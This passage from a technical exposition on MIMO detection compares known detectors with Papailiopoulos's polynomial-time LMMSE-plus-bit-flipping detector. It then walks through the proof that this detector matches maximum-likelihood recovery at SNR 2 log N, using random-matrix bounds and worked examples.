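The number α is called the temperature. If α is very large, the cost barely affects the detector's choices, which are close to coin flips. The walk then mixes quickly, but the right vector is only one of 2^N about equally likely vectors. If α is very small, the stationary distribution concentrates on the ML solution, but the walk may take extremely long to get there. Earlier detectors set α to the standard deviation of the noise, which is 1 here, so that the stationary distribution matched the actual probabilities of the messages. These detectors often did worse at high SNR, where one would expect detection to be easier.

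Hassibi and colleagues looked for the largest α that still gives the true vector a stationary probability of at least 1 over a fixed power of N, on average. Leaving out smaller terms, they found

α² = ρ/log N + √((ρ/log N)² − 2ρ/log N).

The expression under the root is negative when ρ is less than 2 log N, which is also the ML threshold. At ρ = 2 log N the formula gives α² = 2, and at twice that SNR it gives about 6.8. Once the walk has mixed at this temperature, it should reach the true vector in a polynomial number of steps.

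It may not mix in polynomial time, however. If the columns of H are exactly perpendicular, it mixes in about N log N steps at any temperature. Local minima can make it much slower. These are vectors that are not the best but whose cost rises whichever single bit the detector flips, such as (−1, 1) in the two-bit example. Hassibi and colleagues proved that for a fixed channel with a local minimum, the mixing time grows exponentially in 1/α² as α shrinks. By their formula, a two-by-two Gaussian channel has about a 15% chance of having a local minimum. In simulations, large systems always seemed to have at least one.

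Their optimised detector came close to ML performance in simulations with very large numbers of antennas. But they said they could not prove how the mixing time grows with N, and that polynomial mixing was an open problem. Papailiopoulos lists it as still open in 2026.

In 2010 he published a related paper, *MCMC Methods for Integer Least-Squares Problems*, with Hassibi and Alexandros Dimakis, and he thanks Dimakis for discussing the problem with him during his PhD. The 2026 theorem does not settle whether the random walk mixes, because it concerns a different detector.

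### Three methods with a missing guarantee

The generalized power method of Huikang Liu and colleagues (2017) repeatedly takes a step that lowers the objective function and rounds the result to signs. A theorem guarantees exact recovery after finitely many steps, but for random channels it requires at least 20/β² measurements per bit, with β below 1/4, so more than 320. A 64-bit message would need over 20,000 receiving antennas, while the square model has 64.

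Mihailo Stojnic's *Controlled Loosening-Up (CLuP) – Achieving Exact MIMO ML in Polynomial Time* (2019) has a title that sounds like the 2026 result. The method keeps the unknowns inside the box but pushes them towards its corners, subject to a limit on the residual. Stojnic predicts the bit error rate at a fixed SNR and the progress of individual iterations, and in his experiments a few iterations were enough. Papailiopoulos objects that this does not establish exact recovery when the SNR has to grow with N, or a polynomial bound on the total number of iterations.

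Jiuyu Liu, Yi Ma and Rahim Tafazolli (2023) made a similar claim for a projected-Jacobi detector, which combines an iterative equation solver with a step that keeps the estimate within the allowed range. In their title, they claim ML performance with "square-order complexity", meaning the running time grows like N². Their analysis also assumes a fixed SNR. According to Papailiopoulos, it explicitly leaves out how the iterations evolve, and a key step assumes a single wrong bit at the input and output. The analysis therefore gives no bound on the number of iterations and no guarantee for the whole message.

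The table below leaves out two families of methods. Approximate message passing (AMP) is a family of fast iterative estimators, and likelihood-ascent search is a family of bit-flipping methods that includes Papailiopoulos's own detector.

| Method | Proved result | SNR | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere decoding | Always finds an ML solution | Any | On average at least 2^(N/(4ρ+2)) − 1 partial vectors |
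| Semidefinite relaxation | Same answer as ML detection, for binary symbols on a complex channel | At least e^16 N | Polynomial |
| Box relaxation | Exact recovery above the threshold, failure below it | 4 log N to first order | Polynomial |
| Monte Carlo detection | True vector has stationary probability of at least 1 over a power of N, on average | Above 2 log N | About 2N operations per step; no polynomial bound on the mixing time |
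| Generalized power method | Exact recovery with more than 320 measurements per bit | No result for square systems | Finitely many iterations |
| CLuP | Analysis of bit error rate and single iterations | Fixed as N grows | No polynomial bound on the total number of iterations |
| Projected Jacobi | Analysis of pairwise and symbol error rates | Fixed as N grows | N² claimed, with no bound on the number of iterations |

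## The two-step detector and its guarantee

Papailiopoulos's detector uses linear algebra to make a rough guess at the whole message, then corrects the guess one bit at a time. The correction is a form of likelihood-ascent search, which accepts a change only if it raises the candidate's likelihood or, equivalently, lowers the objective f(x).

### The linear estimate

The receiver first computes

b = √(N/ρ) (HᵀH + (N/ρ) I)⁻¹ Hᵀy,

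where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. It then keeps only the sign of each coordinate, rounding an exact zero to +1.

The vector b is the linear minimum-mean-square-error (LMMSE) estimate. If the bits are independent coin flips, b has the smallest average squared distance from the transmitted vector of any linear function of the measurements. In the theorem, the message is fixed, not random, but the detector can use the same formula.

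Another way to understand b is that, among all real vectors z, it minimises

‖y − √(ρ/N) H z‖² + ‖z‖².

The first term is the usual cost function, with real numbers allowed in place of signs. Minimising it alone gives the shortcut from the two-bit example, which solves the N equations exactly. That shortcut magnifies the noise because some eigenvalues of HᵀH are close to zero. The smallest is of order 1/N, and in the corresponding direction the shortcut multiplies the noise by a factor of order N/√ρ. For N = 1,024 and ρ = 2 log N, N/√ρ is 275. Adding N/ρ to every eigenvalue keeps the factor at or below 1/2 in every direction. But it also shrinks the signal, most severely in the directions where the channel is weakest, so rounding b can leave wrong bits.

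### Flipping bits

The gain from flipping bit i of the current vector x is the resulting decrease in cost,

Δ_i(x) = f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped).

Starting from the rounded estimate, the detector repeats the following steps:

1. Compute all N gains.
2. If the largest gain is below 1/N, return the current vector.
3. Otherwise, flip the bit with the largest gain, choosing the lowest-numbered bit if there is a tie.
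4. After 4N⌈log₂ N⌉ flips, return the current vector whatever its gains are.

Here ⌈log₂ N⌉ is the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded up. The limit is 1,536 flips for N = 64 and 40,960 for N = 1,024.

A search that accepted every improvement, however small, would also stop eventually, because the objective would fall with each flip and no vector could repeat. But this guarantees only that it stops within 2^N flips. Requiring each flip to lower the objective by at least 1/N limits the number of flips to N times the starting objective, which still depends on the measurements. The fixed limit in step 4 bounds the running time for every input.

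### The detector on two bits

In the two-bit example, N = ρ = 2, so N/ρ = 1. The matrix HᵀH + I has rows (2, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.06), and Hᵀy is (0.3, 0.17). Solving the system gives b ≈ (0.14, 0.02), which rounds to (1, 1). The transmitted vector was (1, −1), so the second bit is wrong.

| Current vector | Cost | Gain from flipping bit 1 | Gain from flipping bit 2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.05 | 2.40 | 2.92 | Flip bit 2 |
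| (1, −1) | 0.13 | −4.80 | −2.92 | Stop |

By flipping the bit with the largest gain, the detector reaches the right answer in one flip. A search that checked the bits in order and accepted the first improvement would flip bit 1 and get stuck at (−1, 1). Even the largest-gain rule would stop immediately if it started at (−1, 1).

The plain shortcut happened to get both signs right in this case, but it failed when the noise was (0.4, 0.55). With that noise, b ≈ (0.18, 0.15), so the LMMSE estimate also rounds to (1, 1). The gains are 1.60 for the first bit and 1.70 for the second, so the detector again flips the second bit and stops at the correct answer.

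### Running time

Multiplying Hᵀ by H directly takes N³ multiplications, and solving the linear system takes a number of operations proportional to N³, so the total is O(N³).

The flips are cheaper if the detector keeps some intermediate results. Write G for HᵀH and q for Hᵀ(y − √(ρ/N) Hx). Expanding the squares gives the gain from flipping bit j as

Δ_j(x) = −4√(ρ/N) x_j q_j − 4(ρ/N) G_jj.

When the detector flips bit i, it updates q by adding column i of G multiplied by 2√(ρ/N) times the bit's old value. In the two-bit example, this changes q from (−1.6, −1.79) to (0.2, 0.33). Updating q and recalculating all the gains takes O(N) operations per flip, so the whole search takes O(N² log N). Computing every neighbour's cost from scratch would take about N³ operations per flip.

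For N = 1,024, N³ is about 1.1 billion, while even the maximum of 40,960 flips would update only about 42 million entries of q. The linear algebra therefore takes most of the running time, and the total is O(N³).

These counts assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, with each addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or comparison taking one step. Papailiopoulos makes no claim about computers that store a limited number of digits, where a rounding error could reverse the sign of a coordinate of b that is close to zero, or change which of two nearly equal gains is larger. The exact model can also make an algorithm look faster than it is. For example, squaring a number 50 times counts as 50 steps, although the result may have about 2^50 digits.

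This detector does not rely on such huge numbers, and its linear system is usually well conditioned. The largest eigenvalue of HᵀH is about 4N, so after adding N/ρ to every eigenvalue, the largest is at most about 4ρ + 1 times the smallest. At N = 1,024 and ρ = 2 log N, that ratio is about 56, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic handles easily. The proof does not cover finite precision, but it is unlikely to be a serious obstacle in practice.

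### What the theorem guarantees

Let x̂ be the vector that the detector returns. Theorem 2.1(a) states that

sup P(x̂ ≠ x*) → 0 as N → ∞,

where the supremum, or least upper bound, is over every message x* in {−1, +1}^N and every ρ ≥ 2 log N. The probability is over the random draw of H and w. The theorem also guarantees that the detector uses O(N³) operations on every input, including those where it returns the wrong answer.

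The theorem guarantees that for any tolerance, such as 1%, there is a size N₀ beyond which the failure probability stays below that tolerance for every message and every SNR of at least 2 log N. The same N₀ works for all these messages and SNRs, but the theorem does not give its value.

The guarantee covers every message, which adds no difficulty because all messages are equally hard to detect. The stronger claim is that it holds for every SNR ρ ≥ 2 log N, with no extra margin, however ρ varies with N.

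Uniformity means that the guarantee holds for any message chosen without knowledge of the channel H and noise w, not that a single draw of H and w works for every message. If N = 20 and each of the 1,048,576 messages had a 0.1% chance of failure, the detector would fail on an average of about 1,049 messages per draw. An adversary who saw H and w first might be able to pick one of those messages. The theorem also does not guarantee that a draw that succeeds at one SNR will succeed at all higher ones.

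The guarantee also does not hold for every channel matrix. Some matrices have columns so badly aligned that the detector often fails, but such matrices become rare under the Gaussian distribution as N grows.

### In what sense it matches ML detection

The detector and exhaustive ML search have the same first-order threshold, 2 log N, whereas box relaxation needs 4 log N. From 2 log N upwards, the detector and ML search both return the transmitted vector, and therefore agree, with probability tending to one.

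The fast detector and ML detection need not have the same error rate at a given size and SNR. If ML detection failed once in 1,000 transmissions at N = 1,024 and the fast detector failed once in ten, that would not contradict the theorem, which only requires both rates to approach zero as N grows. The theorem also doesn't compare how quickly their error rates fall when N is fixed and the transmitter raises its power.

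When the SNR is below 2 log N − log log N − s_N, both detectors almost always get at least one bit wrong for large N, but one could still make many more errors than the other. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the two have the same bit error rate at a fixed SNR.

### Where the detector came from

*The Family of LML Detectors and the Family of LAS Detectors* (Sun, 2024) traces likelihood-ascent search to Hopfield networks, whose two-state units repeatedly update their values in response to one another. Researchers used these networks to restore damaged images but found that an update could increase the error. In the early 1990s, they modified the networks to check that each change reduced the error.

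*Search algorithms based on eliminating-highest-error and fastest-metric-descent criteria* (Sun, 1998) then applied the same idea to code-division multiple access (CDMA), a form of the multiuser problem in which each user has a separate code, corresponding to a column of H. At each step, its fastest-metric-descent rule makes the change that improves the fit most, as Papailiopoulos's detector does.

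Vardhan, Mohammed and colleagues (2008), in *Large MIMO Detection*, applied the search to systems with hundreds of antennas. They started it from one of three linear estimates, including LMMSE, and checked the bits in circular order. In their simulations with 60 antennas at each end and an SNR of 20 dB, the simplest of these estimates, the matched filter, got about 8% of the bits wrong. The search reduced the error rate to about nine bits in a million. Their channel was complex but carried one bit per transmitting antenna, so it gave two real measurements per bit, which makes detection easier than in Papailiopoulos's square model. They found in simulations that the average number of steps grew in proportion to the number of antennas, but did not prove it.

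Small changes to the search can considerably reduce the SNR it needs. In *Sequential Likelihood Ascent Search Detector for Massive MIMO Systems*, Silva, Marinello Filho and Abrão (2018) adjusted the threshold for accepting a flip. With 32 antennas at each end, their version needed 5 dB less SNR than the conventional search to reach a bit error rate of one in 1,000.

The closest predecessor is in Mohammed, Chockalingam and Rajan (2008), *Asymptotic Analysis of the Performance of LAS Algorithm for Large-MIMO Detection*. Their search already picked the flip with the largest cost decrease, and they started it from the LMMSE estimate in their simulations. It differs from the 2026 detector mainly in having neither the 1/N stopping rule nor a limit on the number of flips. Each antenna sent two bits over a complex channel, giving equal numbers of bits and real measurements, as in the square model.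 (The real channel matrix was not fully independent, however, because each complex coefficient supplies four of its entries.)

### The gap in the 2008 argument

Mohammed and colleagues stated that the search's error probability converges to that of ML detection as the number of antennas grows, both for single bits and for the whole vector. Their proof starts with one fixed candidate d. If no single flip lowers its cost, then according to their Theorem 1, with probability tending to one, no larger group of flips lowers it either, which would make d the ML solution.

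The argument relies on the columns of a large random matrix being nearly perpendicular. For a given group of bits, this usually makes the inner-product term in the change in the objective small compared with the columns' squared lengths.

In Theorem 2, they apply this result to the vector the search returns. The search stops only when no single flip helps, so they conclude that its output is the ML solution with probability tending to one.

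Papailiopoulos points out that this step doesn't follow. Theorem 1 concerns a candidate fixed in advance, while the search's output depends on the channel and noise. An event can be very unlikely for each fixed candidate and still be likely for the candidate the search finds.

For example, take N = 64 and suppose each vector has a 2^(−32) chance of being a trap, a wrong answer that no single flip improves. A given vector would be a trap only about once in 4 billion draws. But there are 2^64 vectors, so a draw would contain about 4 billion traps on average, and a search that stops when no single flip helps could end at any of them.

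Simulations by Hassibi and colleagues suggest that large random channels contain traps. A valid proof therefore has to show that the search avoids them, which probably requires a good starting point. The 2008 argument does not use the starting point, so it would apply equally to a search that began at a random vector.

The proof of Theorem 1 has a similar weakness. It shows that the inner-product term is small for one group of bits at a time. But a candidate is the ML solution only if no group of flips improves it, and the number of groups is exponential in N.

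In some easier settings, every vector that no single flip improves is the ML solution. Sun states a theorem of this kind for systems with more than about 7.2 measurements per bit and, in the notation used here, an SNR proportional to N. A 64-bit message would need at least 460 real measurements, compared with 64 in the square model. His simulations suggest that the search can work well far outside those conditions. With 8,192 bits and slightly fewer measurements than bits, a search from a random start came close to the bit error rate that a non-rigorous calculation predicts for ML detection. That rate is the average fraction of wrong bits, so the result does not show that the search recovers the whole message exactly.

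Repairing the 2008 argument for a fixed SNR would still not prove the new theorem. In Papailiopoulos's model, if the SNR stays fixed as N grows, every detector's chance of recovering the whole vector tends to zero, so two detectors can have the same limiting whole-vector error probability just because both almost always fail. Mohammed and colleagues also gave no bound on the number of flips.

Papailiopoulos avoids the problem of a data-dependent output by proving bounds that hold simultaneously for every vector within a certain Hamming distance of the truth. With probability tending to one, that region contains no traps. It remains to show that the rounded LMMSE estimate lies well inside the region and that the search never leaves it.

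## Why rounding leaves few wrong bits

Papailiopoulos shows that, with probability tending to one, the rounded LMMSE estimate has at most ⌈N/(log N)^(1/4)⌉ wrong bits. This holds for every transmitted message and every ρ of at least 2 log N. The trap-free region extends to about 4N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, so the search starts at no more than about a quarter of that distance.

The bound goes to zero very slowly as a share of N. It allows 62% of the bits to be wrong at N = 1,024 and 52% at N = 1 million, both worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The actual number of errors is far smaller, but this bound is enough for the rest of the proof.

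### From wrong signs to squared error

Rounding gets bit j wrong only if b_j, the linear estimate of that bit, is zero or has the opposite sign from x*_j. Since x*_j is +1 or −1, the two numbers then differ by at least 1. Each wrong bit therefore adds at least 1 to the total squared error, so

number of wrong bits ≤ ‖b − x*‖².

In the two-bit example, b was about (0.14, 0.02) and the transmitted vector was (1, −1), so the squared error is 0.74 + 1.04 = 1.78. Rounding gets only the second bit wrong, but the first still adds 0.74, so the squared error can be much larger than the number of wrong bits.

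Squared error is easier to work with than bit errors because linear algebra gives its average exactly. Müller, Alfano and colleagues (2013), in *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering*, note that the linear detector with the lowest bit error probability is very difficult to construct, but that minimising the squared error gives a linear detector that performs similarly well.

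### The average squared error is a trace

Let

B = (I + (ρ/N) HᵀH)⁻¹.

Substituting the channel model into the formula for b gives

b − x* = −Bx* + √(ρ/N) BHᵀw.

The first term is the error from shrinking the signal, and the second is the noise that gets through.

To compare them, take a direction in which HᵀH/N has eigenvalue λ. In that direction B multiplies a vector by 1/(1 + ρλ). Suppose that the component of x* there has an average square of 1. Shrinkage then contributes 1/(1 + ρλ)² to the average squared error, and noise contributes ρλ/(1 + ρλ)². They add up to 1/(1 + ρλ), which is the eigenvalue of B. Summing over all N directions gives the trace of B, the sum of its eigenvalues:

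E‖b − x*‖² = E tr(B),

where E stands for the average over the channel and noise.

The supposition about x* is correct if the bits are independent coin flips, but it can be wrong for a fixed message and a fixed channel. The channel in the two-bit example is weakest close to the direction (1, −1), so the squared error for that message, averaged over the noise, is 1.89, compared with 0.56 for (1, 1). The trace of B is 1.23, midway between them.

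Averaged over the channel, the identity holds for every fixed message. A Gaussian matrix has no preferred direction, so HO has the same distribution as H for any rotation matrix O. The average of B² is therefore unchanged by every rotation, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix, and that multiple is E tr(B²)/N. Since every message has squared length N, the average shrinkage error E‖Bx*‖² is E tr(B²) whichever message the transmitter sends, the same value as for coin-flip bits.

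### Why a row has to come out

The proof still has to bound the average trace of B. Raising ρ lowers every eigenvalue 1/(1 + ρλ) of B, so a bound at ρ = 2 log N also holds at all higher SNRs. These eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so tr(B) ≤ N, but the proof needs a bound smaller than N by a factor of order √(log N).

Write r_i for row i of H, turned into a column. Then HᵀH is the sum of the N matrices r_i r_iᵀ, one for each receiving antenna. Multiplying B by its inverse and taking the trace gives

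N = tr(B) + (ρ/N) Σ r_iᵀBr_i.

If r is a standard Gaussian vector and M is a fixed matrix, the average of rᵀMr is tr(M). Replacing each r_iᵀBr_i with tr(B) on this basis gives tr(B) = N/(1 + ρ), which is too small. For N = 1,024 and ρ = 13.9 it gives about 69, less than a third of the correct value.

The replacement fails because B depends on r_i. Measurement i gives the receiver information about the signal in the direction r_i, so B is smaller in that direction than in a typical one.

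Papailiopoulos therefore removes the row first. Let B₋ᵢ be the matrix B computed without row i, and let

q_i = (ρ/N) r_iᵀB₋ᵢr_i.

Now r_i and B₋ᵢ are independent. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the change in an inverse when one term of the form rrᵀ is added to the matrix, turns (ρ/N) r_iᵀBr_i into q_i/(1 + q_i). Putting this into the equation for N leaves

tr(B) = Σ 1/(1 + q_i).

This identity holds exactly for every matrix. In the two-bit example, q₁ is 1.648 and q₂ is 0.178, so the sum is 0.378 + 0.849 = 1.227, which matches the trace computed directly.

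The same formula shows that removing a row raises the trace by at most 1, however large the system is. So q_i should be close to (ρ/N) tr(B). Writing t for tr(B)/N, the identity becomes

t = 1/(1 + ρt),

an equation with t on both sides. Its positive solution is

t = (√(1 + 4ρ) − 1)/(2ρ).

For large ρ this is close to 1/√ρ, so at ρ = 2 log N the trace should be about N/√(2 log N).

Leaving out one row or column is a standard technique in random matrix theory. In *Local Marchenko-Pastur Law at the Hard Edge of Sample Covariance Matrices*, Cacciapuoti, Maltsev and Schlein (2012) remove a column for the same reason and derive an equivalent equation.

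### Two bounds that make the estimate rigorous

Let m be the average of tr(B). All the rows have the same distribution, so the trace identity gives

m/N = E[1/(1 + q₁)].

To bound m from above, we only need to show that q₁ is rarely too small. Even when q₁ is too small, 1/(1 + q₁) is at most 1, so these cases add at most their total probability to the average.

q₁ can be too small in two ways. One is that the matrix B₋₁ has an unusually small trace. Its average trace is at least m. The remaining rows are independent, and replacing any one of them changes the trace by at most 2, so McDiarmid's inequality shows that the trace falls below m/2 with probability at most e^(−m²/(8N)).

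The other possibility is that the removed row r₁ points in directions where B₋₁ is small. If B₋₁ is held fixed and its trace is at least m/2, a tail bound for Gaussian quadratic forms shows that r₁ᵀB₋₁r₁ falls below half the trace with probability at most e^(−m/32).

If neither happens, r₁ᵀB₋₁r₁ is at least m/4, and q₁ is at least ρm/(4N). Therefore

m/N ≤ 1/(1 + ρm/(4N)) + e^(−m²/(8N)) + e^(−m/32).

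The exponential terms are small even for moderately sized systems. At N = 1,024, with m at its predicted value of about 241, they are about 0.0008 and 0.0005.

To solve the inequality, Papailiopoulos separates two cases. If m is at most 4√(N log N), it is already below the target for all but small N. If m is larger, each exponential is at most 1/N² once N exceeds about 2,000. Dropping the 1 from the first denominator and multiplying through by Nm then gives, at ρ = 2 log N,

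m² ≤ 2N²/log N + 2.

He rounds this up to a simpler bound:

E tr(B) ≤ 2N/√(log N).

This is about 2.8 times the predicted leading term. Part of the difference comes from twice accepting half of the typical value, and part from the final rounding. The proof uses only the order of growth, which is correct.

### From the average to a single transmission

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds a level a with probability at most m/a. Applying it to the squared error with a = N/(log N)^(1/4) gives

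P(more than N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits) ≤ 2/(log N)^(1/4).

The right-hand side goes to zero, though extremely slowly.

The average squared error is smaller than N by a factor of order √(log N). Papailiopoulos chose the power 1/4, which splits this factor into two equal factors of order (log N)^(1/4). He uses one to make the number of wrong bits small and the other to make failure unlikely. Any limit that grows faster than N/√(log N) would also work, but he notes that a tighter one would not strengthen the final theorem.

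### The Marchenko–Pastur prediction

The formula for t also follows from a theorem that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967. For a large square matrix H with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the eigenvalues of HᵀH/N spread out between 0 and 4 with density

(1/2π) √((4 − x)/x).

Averaging 1/(1 + ρx) over this density gives exactly (√(1 + 4ρ) − 1)/(2ρ). At ρ = 13.9 the average is 0.235, which gives a total squared error of about 241 for 1,024 bits. According to Müller and colleagues, David Tse and Stephen Hanly used a more general form of the theorem to predict how well linear receivers separate users.

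The square root also comes from the density, which grows like 1/√x near zero, so weak directions are fairly common. At ρ = 13.9, about 17% of the eigenvalues lie below 1/ρ, where the corresponding eigenvalues of B are above 1/2. These directions contribute roughly half of the trace.

But the theorem, as usually stated, does not apply when ρ grows with N. It describes the average of a fixed function over the eigenvalues as N grows, and here the function 1/(1 + ρx) changes with N. It drops more and more steeply near x = 0, which Cacciapuoti and colleagues call the hard edge of the spectrum. Papailiopoulos credits the statistician Boaz Nadler with pointing out both the sharper prediction and this obstacle to using it.

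The limiting density of the eigenvalues can't by itself rule out a tr(B) much larger than N/√(log N). Suppose a share 1/log log N of the eigenvalues moved to zero. That share vanishes as N grows, so the limiting density would be the same. But each of those eigenvalues would contribute 1 to tr(B), for a total of N/log log N, which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of N/√(log N).

Götze and Tikhomirov (2007), in *The rate of convergence of spectra of sample covariance matrices*, compared the expected share of eigenvalues below each point x with the Marchenko–Pastur share. They proved that the largest difference is at most a constant times 1/√N, even for square matrices, and cited their earlier proof of a 1/N rate for Gaussian entries. For every ρ, the error in the predicted average of tr(B)/N is no larger than the largest difference, because 1/(1 + ρx) falls as x increases, by at most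 1 in total.

For Gaussian channels, the average trace therefore differs from N times the Marchenko–Pastur value by at most a constant, even when ρ = 2 log N. This would give a sharper bound in the first half of the proof than the leave-one-row argument does. Papailiopoulos's approach has the advantage of using only a few textbook inequalities.

In *Rate of Convergence of the Expected Spectral Distribution Function* (2014), Götze and Tikhomirov extended the 1/N rate to independent entries with bounded eighth moments. The trace estimate therefore does not require Gaussian entries, although the rotation argument for fixed messages still does.

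### How many bits are actually wrong

The Marchenko–Pastur value also gives an estimate of the number of wrong bits. In the LMMSE estimate of a single bit, the ratio of signal power to interference-plus-noise power is about 1/t − 1. If the interference and noise together are approximately Gaussian, rounding gets the bit wrong with probability Q(√(1/t − 1)). At N = 1,024 and ρ = 13.9, the ratio is 3.26 and the probability is 3.6%, or about 36 wrong bits.

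The table gives each quantity as a share of N, at ρ = 2 log N.

| N | Predicted squared error | Proved bound on average squared error | Wrong bits allowed by the proof | Estimated wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 23.5% | 76% | 62% | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 17.3% | 54% | 52% | 1.4% |
| 10^100 | 4.6% | 13% | 26% | 0.0002% |

(The derivation of the proved bound starts to work at N of about 2,000, so the 76% in the first row only illustrates the formula.)

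The estimated share of wrong bits falls as N grows, but their number rises, so rounding alone does not achieve exact recovery at this SNR. By the same estimate, with 1,024 antennas, the expected number of wrong bits falls to one only when ρ reaches about 102. The corresponding count for ML detection falls to one at ρ = 9.6. For large N, rounding alone would need ρ to be about 4(log N)².

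## Why bit flipping then reaches the exact answer

The rounded LMMSE estimate usually contains errors, and the search has to correct all of them. But the detector can only compare objective values, and the flip that lowers the objective most sometimes changes a correct bit.

A three-bit example shows how this happens. Let N = ρ = 3, so √(ρ/N) = 1, and let H have rows (1, 0, −0.4), (0, 1, −0.4) and (0, 0, 0.5). The transmitter sends (1, 1, 1), and there is no noise. The search starts at (−1, −1, 1), with the first two bits wrong.

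| Wrong bits | Cost | Gain from bit 1 | Gain from bit 2 | Gain from bit 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.12 | Flip bit 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −4.12 | Flip bit 1 |
| 2, 3 | 3.08 | −0.80 | 0.80 | −0.92 | Flip bit 2 |
| 3 | 2.28 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 2.28 | Flip bit 3 |
| None | 0.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −2.28 | Stop |

The first flip makes the only correct bit wrong, but the search still recovers the message. The number of wrong bits rises before it falls, while the objective decreases at every step. Papailiopoulos therefore measures the search's progress by the objective rather than by Hamming distance from the true message.

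The search can also stop at a trap, a wrong vector that no single flip improves. Hassibi and colleagues constructed channels with exponentially many traps. Half of the columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Each of the remaining columns is paired with one of these, points in the opposite direction and is slightly longer. If both bits of a pair are wrong, their effects on the received signal nearly cancel, but correcting only one of them raises the cost sharply. Each pair can be right or wrong independently, so without noise there are at least 2^(N/2) − 1 traps, or about 4.3 billion for N = 64. In their simulations, the average number of traps in random channels also grew rapidly with N, so we can't expect to prove that the whole space is free of them.

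The third difficulty is that the search's path depends on H and w, which Mohammed and colleagues overlooked in 2008. One way around this is to use separate data for the two stages. Abbe, Bandeira and Hall (2014) did this for random networks with hidden communities in *Exact Recovery in the Stochastic Block Model*. They used some of the network's information to find a rough division into communities and the rest to correct it node by node, reaching the best possible threshold.

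A square MIMO system has too few measurements to split between the first stage and the search. If the search used only half of them, the penalty for each wrong bit would halve, and the threshold for a single wrong bit would double to 4 log N. If the search used nearly all of them, the first stage would have too few. The LMMSE estimate is zero in every direction its measurements don't cover, so it would miss most of the message.

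*Iterative Algorithm for Discrete Structure Recovery* (Gao and Zhang, 2019) analyses a general method that reuses the same data at every step. It shows that each step at least halves the error, apart from a small term that remains. One application is finding the signs of the coefficients in a regression, where an earlier method had needed an independent data set. Papailiopoulos points out that this result does not cover his problem. The result requires fewer than half of the coefficients to be nonzero, and far fewer nonzero coefficients than measurements. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, a message with equal numbers of each has half of its coefficients nonzero. His problem also has only as many measurements as bits.

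Papailiopoulos's bounds hold simultaneously for every set of errors up to a certain size, so they apply to any path the search takes as long as the set of errors stays within that size.

### Two identities

Suppose again that every transmitted bit is +1. Let k be the number of wrong bits in the current vector x, and let v be the sum of the corresponding columns of H. Each wrong bit is −1 instead of +1, so the residual is w + 2√(ρ/N) v. At the truth it is just w. Expanding the squares gives the excess cost, the amount by which the cost of x exceeds the cost of the truth:

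f(x) − f(x*) = 4(ρ/N)‖v‖² + 4√(ρ/N) w·v.

As with a single wrong bit, the first term is the penalty and the second comes from the noise.

Correcting wrong bit i subtracts 2√(ρ/N) h_i from the residual, so the gain is

Δ_i = 4√(ρ/N) h_i·w + 8(ρ/N) h_i·v − 4(ρ/N)‖h_i‖².

The middle term depends on how column i lines up with all the other wrong columns, which makes individual gains hard to control. Papailiopoulos adds up the gains from all k wrong bits instead. The inner products h_i·v then add up to ‖v‖², and the total is

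4 [ (ρ/N)(2‖v‖² − Σ‖h_i‖²) + √(ρ/N) w·v ],

where the sum is over the wrong bits. At least one wrong bit must offer a gain no smaller than the average, which is this total divided by k. The detector takes the largest gain among all N bits, so its next flip lowers the cost by at least that much, even if it flips a correct bit.

The total equals the excess cost plus 4(ρ/N)(‖v‖² − Σ‖h_i‖²). If the columns for the wrong bits were perpendicular to each other, this extra term would vanish, and any vector with a higher cost than the true one would have a flip that lowers its cost.

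In the two-bit example, the sign change makes both transmitted bits +1. At the trap, the wrong columns are then (1, 0) and (−0.9, −0.5). Their squared lengths are 1 and 1.06, but their sum has a squared length of only 0.26. The excess cost is 0.52, while the total gain is −6.68.

A negative total doesn't always mean a trap. In the second row of the three-bit table, the gains add up to −2.52, but two of them are positive. The averaging argument can therefore miss a useful flip, but a positive average guarantees that one exists.

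The proof now needs only to control two random quantities, the lengths of the column sums and the noise term. Suppose that ‖v‖² is within a fraction ε of its typical value Nk, that no single column has squared length above (1 + ε)N, and that √(ρ/N) w·v lies between −ηρk and ηρk. Then

- the excess cost is between 4(1 − ε − η)ρk and 4(1 + ε + η)ρk, and
- some wrong bit offers a gain of at least 4(1 − 3ε − η)ρ.

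The error ε counts three times in the gain, twice through the term 2‖v‖² and once through the individual column lengths. To rule out traps, the proof needs 3ε + η < 1 for every set of wrong bits in the range.

### Many wrong bits

The controlled range extends to 4N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits. Papailiopoulos splits it at N/(log N)³ wrong bits, rounding both numbers up, and calls the part above the split the outer region.

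In the outer region, the proof uses ε = 1/4 and η = 1/8. The excess cost is then between 2.5ρk and 5.5ρk, and flipping some wrong bit gives a gain of at least ρ/2.

The proof of these tolerances starts with one fixed set of k wrong bits. The sum of k independent Gaussian columns, divided by √k, is a standard Gaussian vector. Its squared length differs from N by more than 25% with probability at most 2e^(−N/128). Only a vanishing share of the bits can be wrong, so the number of possible sets is much smaller than e^(N/128) when N is large enough. By the union bound, it is then unlikely that any set violates the length bound.

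Next, hold the channel fixed. The noise term for one set is a Gaussian variable with variance at most 1.25ρk, so it exceeds ρk/8 in size with probability at most 2e^(−ρk/160). At ρ = 2 log N, this is 2N^(−k/80). The exponent looks weak, but in the outer region there are relatively few sets for each wrong bit. Since N/k is less than (log N)³, the number of sets of size k is at most

(e (log N)³)^k.

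A power of log N eventually falls behind any fixed power of N, even N^(1/80), so the union bound works here too.

"Eventually" can mean extremely large N. With explicit constants in the set count, the union bound for the column lengths falls below 1 only when N has more than 100 trillion digits. The detector may work well at ordinary sizes, but this part of the proof doesn't cover them.

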